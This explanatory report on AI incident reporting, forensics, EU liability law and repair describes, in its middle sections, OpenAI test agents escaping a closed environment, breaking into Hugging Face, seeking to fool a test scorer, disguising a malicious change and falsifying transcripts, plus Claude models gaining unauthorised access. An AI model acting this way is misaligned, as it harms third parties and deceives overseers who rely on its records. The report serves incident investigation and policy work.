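In a peer-reviewed study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or individuals. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

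| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or the kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

They checked the search by reading every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents from the last two rows, and found no missed disclosures. The general language was often only distantly related to the event. It matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

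The few incidents that companies did disclose mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the missing disclosures do not show that anyone broke the law. An incident can seriously harm someone and still be financially unimportant to a company the size of Alphabet. The five companies with the most incidents, all very large, disclosed 3 of 254, while the other 16 disclosed 4 of 53. These numbers are small, but the difference is consistent with companies disclosing only what could affect their results.

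Allmendinger and colleagues used an easier test. They checked whether a company's filings mentioned the same type of risk before the incident or in the next filing afterwards. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not mentioned it either time. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to areas such as the information ecosystem and democratic processes. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the kind of harm caused when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but had not mentioned the kind caused when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

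If the vendor of the loan assistant were publicly listed, its annual report would probably warn that AI can produce biased results, but it would not mention the 20 extra refusals a month. The disclosure duty exists to protect investors, and the companies seem to be roughly meeting it.

### Why a count is not a rate

None of these records shows how dangerous a system is, because the number of reports depends on three things at once:

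reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

The number of uses is the exposure. Suppose two loan assistants have the following records after a year:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 20,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Share of wrongful refusals reported | 1% | 1% |
| Reports | 200 | 20 |
| Reports per 10,000 applications | 1 | 2 |

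Assistant A has ten times as many reports as B, but it is half as likely to wrongly refuse an applicant. Dividing reports by applications ranks the two correctly, but only because people report the same share of errors in both cases. If people reported only 0.25% of B's errors, there would be 5 reports, or 0.5 per 10,000 applications. B's report rate would then be half of A's, even though its error rate is twice as high.

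Incident reports also gave a misleading comparison of two types of implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* compares reports of unnecessary shocks with the number of devices distributed. The result is 3.5% for the type placed under the skin and 0.2% for the type with a wire through a vein, yet trials and large registries found comparable rates for the two types. This is probably because doctors report problems with the first type when they are unsure how to treat them, but deal with problems in the second type themselves.

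Trends over time have the same weakness. Reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery rose from eight to 100 after its maker added AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI may have made the device worse, but surgeons may also have used it in more operations or become more willing to report problems. The device's current owner says in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. This is a fair reason not to treat the reports as proof that the device caused harm, but it also means they cannot show that the device is safe.

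For cars, the natural measure of exposure is distance driven. The 1,493 crashes would mean 1.5 crashes per million miles if the vehicles had driven a billion miles, and 15 if they had driven 100 million. NHTSA's crash reports do not include that distance, and Espeland (2026), who presented the same data for the agency, states that the figures do not support any safety claims. In healthcare, *From model failure to system harm* (2026) finds no single estimate of harm from AI that is based on a known amount of use.

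Providers could supply much of what is missing. The vendor's logs already record how many applications each version of the assistant processed, so a reporting form could include a field for that number. The share of harms that go unreported is harder to find. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes adverse event systems as passive, meaning that the authority collects what others send in. To learn what those reports leave out, somebody has to check a random sample of cases. The bank does this when its experts review a sample of refusals, and an authority could compare the errors they find with the reports it received.

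Incident reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered, even without exposure data. MAUDE contains only two reports about a system that sends heart rate alerts to hospital staff, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the right people. A regulator can see that this deserves an investigation without knowing the failure rate.

### What software records have

Security teams can combine vulnerability records from many sources more easily than AI incident records can be combined, because vulnerability records share a numbering system. A publicly known vulnerability in a widely used program normally gets one CVE identifier, which vendors, researchers and authorities all use. AI incidents have no shared identifier, so the same event may have one number in the AI Incident Database, another in the OECD's monitor and only a title on the developer's website. The CVE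 system does not fill this gap. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers, for instance, excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and other problems with model behaviour.

Software vulnerabilities also have a common severity scale from 0 to 10. The FDA sorts its reports by outcome into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, while OpenAI labels some of its cases "critical" by its own standard. Chincholikar and Chawla found an existing severity rating for only 40 of their 307 incidents and rated the rest themselves. These records don't show whether a "critical" breach of a government website is more serious than an injury from a medical device.

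Without shared identifiers, removing duplicates takes a lot of work. Ren and colleagues found 909 safety notices that matched the devices they studied. After they removed notices about accessories and other irrelevant matters, 686 remained. Only 179 of these were unique, so counting all 686 would have given almost four times the correct number.

Software's advantage is limited because its shared identifiers and severity scores describe weaknesses in programs, not the incidents that follow, and nobody has a reliable count of all break-ins. McGregor still recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because the institutions for security data already exist and companies resist them less. This would probably produce usable records soonest for break-ins by AI agents. It would not help people whom a working system treats unfairly, and their cases are already the least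 likely to appear in any of the records.

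## Evidence: preserving and investigating what happened

An incident report is one party's account, and somebody has to establish whether it is true before a court awards compensation or an engineer chooses a repair. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026), who works at the American bank Capital One, observes that security teams know what an AI agent is allowed to do and asks whether they can prove what it did. Any organisation that deploys AI could face that question.

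### What makes a record usable

Digital forensics is the practice of collecting and examining computer records so that other people can rely on the conclusions. A forensic record should have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it. An investigator usually makes an exact copy of a log, computes its hash and works on the copy. If the hash still matches a year later, the copy has not changed.

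A hash only protects a record from changes made after the hash is computed. If an employee edits the log of a refused loan on 15 March and an investigator hashes it on 16 March, the hash protects the edited version. Careful software teams therefore send each log entry, as the system writes it, to a separate store where nobody can change or delete it.

The record should also be complete, or at least have known gaps. An investigator can check for gaps by comparing it with a record someone else kept. If the bank's web log lists 412 assessments on 14 March and the vendor's AI log lists 409, somebody has to explain the three missing assessments.

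The chain of custody is a written account of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. A transcript from the loan assistant may pass from the model supplier to the vendor, then to the bank and its lawyers. Without a record of each transfer, the other side in a lawsuit can suggest that someone altered the transcript.

Attribution links an action to the people or systems responsible for it. A log entry for employee 117 shows which account confirmed the refusal, but a colleague might have used that employee's password. For an AI agent, an investigator needs to know which model acted, in which run and on whose instructions, and which company operated it.

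### What AI adds

An engineer can rebuild an old version of an ordinary program from archived code. The vendor cannot do this with the model behind its assistant, because the model is on the supplier's servers and the supplier regularly retires old versions. Somebody therefore has to freeze the model by keeping the exact version that ran and the software that ran it. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Keeping the model loaded on chips for customers is expensive, but a supplier could avoid that expense by taking an old version out of service and reloading it only for an investigation.

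Even with a frozen model, an agent's run is harder to reproduce than a loan recommendation, because the agent may have interacted with websites and other agents that have since changed. Investigators therefore depend on the original record.

That record may be far too long for people to read, and the system under investigation may have written part of it. Human intruders also delete logs, but a transcript contains text that the agent wrote, such as its reasoning and its summary of what it did. An investigator should give more weight to entries written by the surrounding software, such as the time and result of each tool call, provided that the agent could not reach that software.

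### Article 73(6): no changes before informing the authorities

After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk AI system must promptly investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

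The EU's medical device regulation has almost the same rule. Opening a broken insulin pump can destroy the evidence of why it broke, so the manufacturer should tell the authority before opening it. Evidence is easier to preserve with software, because an engineer can experiment on a copy and leave the original unchanged.

People may be suffering harm while the evidence is being preserved. When the bank's lawyers conclude on 22 May 2028 that the assistant discriminates, it is wrongly refusing about one extra applicant from the affected group every working day. The vendor's engineers will want to reword the assistant's instructions that afternoon. If they overwrite the old version, nobody can later test whether the wording, the document reader or the model caused the difference in refusals.

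In this case the conflict is mostly avoidable. The article requires the provider to inform the authorities but does not require it to wait for permission, and switching a system off does not alter it. The bank can stop using the assistant and have employees assess applications. The vendor can then copy the assistant's code, settings, instructions and logs, tell the authority what it plans to change, and make the change the same day.

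Preserving evidence is harder when people cannot safely switch the system off, as with one that helps control a power grid. The provider may have to make an emergency fix first, phoning the authority only minutes before. The article's restriction on investigations seems to cover repairs too, though a provider could argue otherwise. The same paragraph includes corrective action in the investigation that the provider must carry out, and a repair can destroy evidence as thoroughly as a careless test.

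Article 73(6) also does not bind the model supplier, which could retire the relevant model version the day after the vendor reports an incident. The vendor's contract should let the vendor ask the supplier to keep a particular version, and should specify how long the supplier will keep it.

### Logs in court

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Injured people often cannot prove a defect because the manufacturer has all the records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.

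The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which is important when the evidence is a log with millions of entries. If the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

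If an AI system missed a patient's tumour, the patient could use the directive to obtain the log of the scan and the version of the model that read it. The refused loan applicant could not use it this way, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself create liability.

The applicant would have to rely on other laws, mainly the GDPR. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the competing interests. The ruling concerns automated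 decisions, and the bank will say that employee 117 made this one. But the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, and an employee who confirms a recommendation after 28 seconds is probably doing so.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but these rules generally let injured people sue up to ten years after a product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Deleting logs early is risky for a company, even though it cannot be made to disclose a log that it lawfully deleted years before. The log might have helped its defence, for example by showing that the system flagged the tumour and the doctor ignored it. The directive also lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Once a company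 can foresee a claim, it should stop deleting the relevant logs.

### How two companies found out that they had the same incident

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 left far more evidence than most AI incidents. The victim, the company responsible and outside researchers have all described it, and each had different records.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be closed, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

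| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server; OpenAI takes it offline and keeps its storage |
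| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent system has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder took any OpenAI data |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their evidence |
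| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from routine security alerts. It had a detailed record of the intruder's actions, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI, by contrast, knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had harmed. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The credentials alone did not prove a connection, since two different intruders can steal the same ones, but an unrelated attacker is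 very unlikely to have left traces of both the account and the server.

This was ordinary forensic work, and it succeeded because each company had kept records that the other could check. It was completed a week after the break-in ended and 23 days after the alarm that OpenAI's staff chose not to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

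Investigators can know whose agents broke in without knowing who is legally responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law mostly covers intentional access, and a transcript can show what an agent was trying to do without showing that any person intended the access.

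### What each set of records could show

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which Schneier quotes. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July. They took most of these from the agents' own logs, which they retrieved from an outside machine while fighting off the attack, and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. The matching was essential because the agents had controlled the machine that held their logs, but not all of the systems that recorded the effects of their actions.

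Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it estimates would usually take days. The security training organisation SANS now asks companies, in a readiness questionnaire based on the incident, whether they could make the same switch without going through procurement.

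The victim's evidence was less reliable about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Researchers who later read the agents' written reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve as set. The distinction hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it matters for fixing the problem, because better protection of the answers would not stop agents that are looking for a way to deceive the scorer.

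OpenAI had to contain the agents and preserve evidence at the same time. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six processes the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They copied the outside account's files before removing them. Later they wiped the compromised machines they knew of and began rebuilding the rest of the affected system. Wiping machines is normal after a break-in, but it erases any evidence that nobody has copied.

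OpenAI also encrypted the main model involved, an internal research model, and closed off access to it. This preserved the model and made it safe, but prevented outside investigators from running it.

OpenAI's account calls for some caution. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI also states that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked to assist its lawyers. In the United States, this arrangement can help a company keep the experts' work out of court, but it failed for Capital One in 2020, when a federal court ordered the company to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

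### Six days at OpenAI

Two outside organisations examined the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

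The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can make agents look more focused on the attack than they were. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then tested whether this set was complete, without relying on OpenAI's assurances, by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in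 their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This figure is rough because, with a sample of 100, even a perfect result would be consistent with up to 3% missing.

The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, which almost any web log includes. OpenAI said it did not have the time and computing power to reconstruct these timestamps. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

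Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts examined. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed better falsifications. The integrity of the message board was also uncertain because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights on its server, though the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages. SANS's questionnaire distinguishes between a company that can prove nobody tampered with its evidence and one that can only say it found no sign of tampering, and the investigation reached the second level of confidence.

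Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts contained 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators, a model could process them all once in about seven minutes. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.

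These AI readers produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one episode, an agent hid a malicious change behind an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change.

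GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not have done the work in six days without AI, and presumably no other available model was as practical. In future investigations, a different company's model could repeat part of the analysis, and people could read a small random sample in full to measure how often the AI readers make mistakes.

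### Was the investigation independent?

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credit. But the parties agreed in advance on a scope of seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the question of whether the nature of the test had contributed. The scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security compromise extended, or how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

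OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report had over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention. In a footnote, they also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings and are unusually honest in disclosing this, but it is a real conflict of interest.

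Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. Others want the government to investigate. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, argues that it must examine the systemic failures itself, with a view to regulation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports calls for a new federal investigative agency. The usual comparison is with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States:

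| | Air accident board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | The investigators and OpenAI agreed it |
| Access | The board takes charge of the wreckage and can issue subpoenas | OpenAI supplied data on request |
| The company's role | Its engineers help to establish the facts, but the board determines the cause | It commented on drafts and could redact |
| Time to the main report | Usually a year or more | About six weeks after the breach |

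METR got less access than it had asked for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators read nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

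Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent because it brought outsiders in while OpenAI was still investigating. They have a good case, since no public body had the power to demand those transcripts in July, and without an agreement the public would have had only OpenAI's version. The investigation also corrected the victim's account of the motive and revealed that some of the evidence was false.

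The critics are right about scope, though. The most important question for other companies may be why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the only answer still comes from OpenAI. Air accident boards also depend on manufacturers for expertise, so the decisive difference is that the company under investigation cannot choose the questions. A public board could order a developer to preserve all evidence on the first day, set the scope of the investigation, and then hire people like METR's researchers to examine the evidence.

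*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind in Congress. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation, much as METR did. A new board without subpoena power would improve little except the choice of questions.

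### The ten key practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover incident handling from preparation to public disclosure. They build on existing guidance and cite it throughout. Of the first thirteen recommendations, ten cite a specific control in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two cite only NIST's incident response guide, and one has no citation. The one without a citation is to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits. Operators of ordinary programs don't need this advice, because those programs do not interpret their instructions.

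For each practice, the table gives the nearest control in the Framework and a judgement of what AI agents add. The control is not necessarily the one the agencies cite.

| Practice | Nearest existing control | What is new with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Least privilege; protected networks | Limits on communication between agents |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Exercises; sorting incidents by severity | Severity scores for uninstructed actions |
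| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Monitoring of networks and software | Searching for notes that agents leave one another |
| 4. Validating and securing monitors | Security tests, in part | The monitor may be an AI model with its own errors |
| 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence | Preserving the integrity and origin of incident data | Freezing models; records that agents may have falsified |
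| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Containing incidents | A policy on when to stop a model or a test |
| 7. Checking containment before resuming | Verifying restored systems | Whether the agent could get out again by another route |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Notifying those affected | Only the developer may know whose agent it was |
| 9. Notifying government | Notifying those affected | Reports of near misses that harmed nobody |
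| 10. Sharing information publicly | Public updates on recovery | Explaining a model's behaviour as well as a security weakness |

Advice that cites an old control can still be new. For example, the recommendation to limit communication between agents cites a control on protecting networks from unauthorised use. Security teams have applied that control for years, but mainly against intruders, not to stop hundreds of copies of their own software from working together.

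According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to review. The warning is sound, but having people read more of the data cannot be the main answer. Alarms that do not depend on a model's judgement are more promising, such as one triggered when a test machine contacts an address not on its approved list. A conventional security tool raised the alarms of 27 June and 19 July.

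The fifth practice, preserving evidence, has the strongest foundation in existing work. The Cybersecurity Framework already tells organisations to collect incident data, preserve its integrity and origin, and record what investigators do. The Hugging Face case suggests that developers should also record the time of every action, keep a copy of the transcript that agents cannot access, and give approved outsiders a way to run the frozen model in isolation. The last measure would have helped METR most, but a model that has already broken out once might do so again.

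The sixth and seventh practices mostly concern who decides on shutdowns and restarts. Johnson reports that the guidance calls for companies to have shutdown policies and for executives to approve restarts only after they have learned the risks. In OpenAI's case, on-call staff judged that the test did not have to stop, and testing resumed the day after a rebuilt server came online. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, but an internal test, unlike a bank's website, can usually wait.

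NIST had begun to consider AI in incident response before the breach. In a May presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that AI can play several roles in an incident, including the target of an attack and a tool for deceiving people.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices, which mainly advise developers, leave victims dangerously exposed. The eighth practice asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary. Hugging Face had to spend days reconstructing the attack without knowing who was behind it, and could do so because it has its own AI engineers and powerful computers. An ordinary hospital or school would probably have to wait for the developer to contact it.

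## Repair and audit: showing that fixes and controls work

After investigators find out why a system failed, someone has to repair it and show that the repair works. Software teams have an established routine for doing this with vulnerabilities, but it depends on finding the faulty code, which nobody can do when the fault is a tendency in a model's behaviour.

### From private report to public advisory

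Suppose the vendor's document reader opens payslips with an open-source PDF library. A researcher discovers that a file with a specially written title makes the library run commands on the server, and privately tells the volunteers who maintain the library. The volunteers reproduce the problem and obtain a CVE identifier from an organisation authorised to issue them.

A maintainer then writes a patch, which may be a single line that makes the library treat titles as plain text. The maintainer also adds a regression test, a small program that opens a file with such a title and checks that no command runs. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new. It runs before every later release, so nobody can bring the vulnerability back unnoticed.

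When the patched version is out, the maintainers publish an advisory with the identifier, the affected versions, the severity and the version that fixes the problem. The vendor may never have heard of the researcher, but its scanning software compares the advisory with a list of the assistant's components and finds a match. The vendor updates the library, runs its own tests and tells the bank.

### Software repair is strained too

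AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers and companies access to its strongest models for this purpose, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the vulnerabilities it reports to open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports what a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted in the ledger's update of 2 November:

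| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found in total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| of which duplicates | 1,654 |
| of which withdrawn | 419 |
| of which not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| of which marked fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the listed vulnerabilities have been fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total grew by nearly 12,000 after early September, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

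Much of the delay comes before any maintainer starts work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate vulnerabilities at over 29,000, of which its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. According to Poireault, the company also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. This leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often unpaid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

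VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judges the project harshly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, objects that the ledger covers only open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find and fix a vulnerability in its own products, the fix never appears in the ledger. The figure of 217 is therefore a poor measure of the project's total benefit, but it is good evidence that open-source maintainers cannot keep up.

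Even in ordinary software, passing a test does not prove that a patch has repaired a vulnerability. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and did not wrongly change what the program does. Few patches met this standard. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code, and others added checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. The researchers work for the security company 1Password and chose hard cases, and newer models may do better.

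### Repairing a flaw

Suppose a debt advice charity notices that the bank keeps refusing loans to freelancers who can easily afford them. The charity writes to the bank, which passes the report to the vendor. Because the assistant's output varies, the vendor measures how often it wrongly refuses applicants. The rate is 6% for applicants with irregular income and 1% for everyone else.

Up to this point the vendor has followed roughly the same steps as for a vulnerability. But there is no line of code to change, and the vendor has to choose among four quite different repairs:

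| Repair | Who can do it | Likely time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: send every refusal of an applicant with irregular income to a senior employee | Vendor and bank | Hours | The flaw remains, and the filter misses applicants it fails to recognise |
| Instruction change: tell the assistant to average irregular income over a year | Vendor | Days | The new wording may change how the assistant treats other applicants |
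| Rollback to an earlier model version | Vendor, if the supplier still offers it | Days | The earlier version's own flaws return |
| Retraining | Model supplier | Weeks or months | It affects all the supplier's customers, who may not want the change |

The AI Act does not rank these options. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform deployers. A filter can count as corrective action because it removes the danger, even though the cause remains.

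A filter can also make a problem look fixed when it isn't. In 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI privately and published their findings 90 days later. A supplier can block that request, but the model has still memorised the text, and another request may produce it.

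The vendor also needs a substitute for the regression test. To show that the assistant now wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of qualified applicants with irregular income, it needs to test about 300 such applications with no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The vendor also has to test applications from people who cannot afford a loan, because an assistant told to be more generous about irregular income may start accepting them.

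Some incidents need both kinds of repair. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. An engineer can correct the configuration quickly, but that would not have prevented a similar incident at the British AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic had also described both behavioural problems in documents about earlier models. A software company that shipped new versions with a known vulnerability would be expected to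 justify doing so, but AI developers do not yet have a reliable way to remove such tendencies.

### Disclosing flaws to everyone affected

The charity told only the bank. Other lenders may use the same assistant, and other products may use the same model and undervalue irregular income too. For a software vulnerability, a CVE identifier would link the reports about all these systems, but no shared identifier for AI flaws appears to be in general use.

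*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and more than thirty other researchers, proposes a system for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws. The system would combine a standard form for flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that legally protect good-faith researchers and cover more than security flaws, and a centre that passes each report to every company it may concern. The legal protection matters in the bank's case because a charity that submitted invented applications to test for discrimination could break the bank's terms of use or be accused of fraud.

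By early December 2026, companies and legislators had adopted only pieces of this. Anthropic has offered rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. Developers that signed the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators keep to certain conditions. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy, but only for vulnerabilities. That requirement could cover text in a payslip that tricks the assistant, but not the assistant's tendency to undervalue freelancers. No coordination centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed appears to be operating.

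There are reasonable objections to copying the software system, mainly for flaws that somebody can exploit. People discover new jailbreaks constantly, and giving each one a number would fill a register with small variations on one weakness. The company may also be unable to fix a problem within 90 days, and publishing it at that deadline would alert attackers to a weakness that may last for years. These objections do not apply to a flaw like undervaluing irregular income, where publication would let other lenders check their own decisions.

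A related proposal from the G7's cybersecurity working group would extend the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to cover models and training data. With such a list, a lender could check within minutes whether a product contains a model with a reported flaw. But AISI Japan's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) points out that the list does not cover how an AI system behaves while it runs. The lender would still have to test whether the flaw affects its own decisions.

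### The supplier updates the model: who tests again?

Three days before the refusal of 14 March 2028, the model supplier replaced the version behind the name that the vendor's software requests. Each of the three firms can test something that the others cannot:

| Firm | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's general abilities and safety | Loan recommendations |
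| Vendor | The assistant, on old applications with agreed answers | The bank's current applicants |
| Bank | The assistant, on its own recent applications | Anything inside the model |

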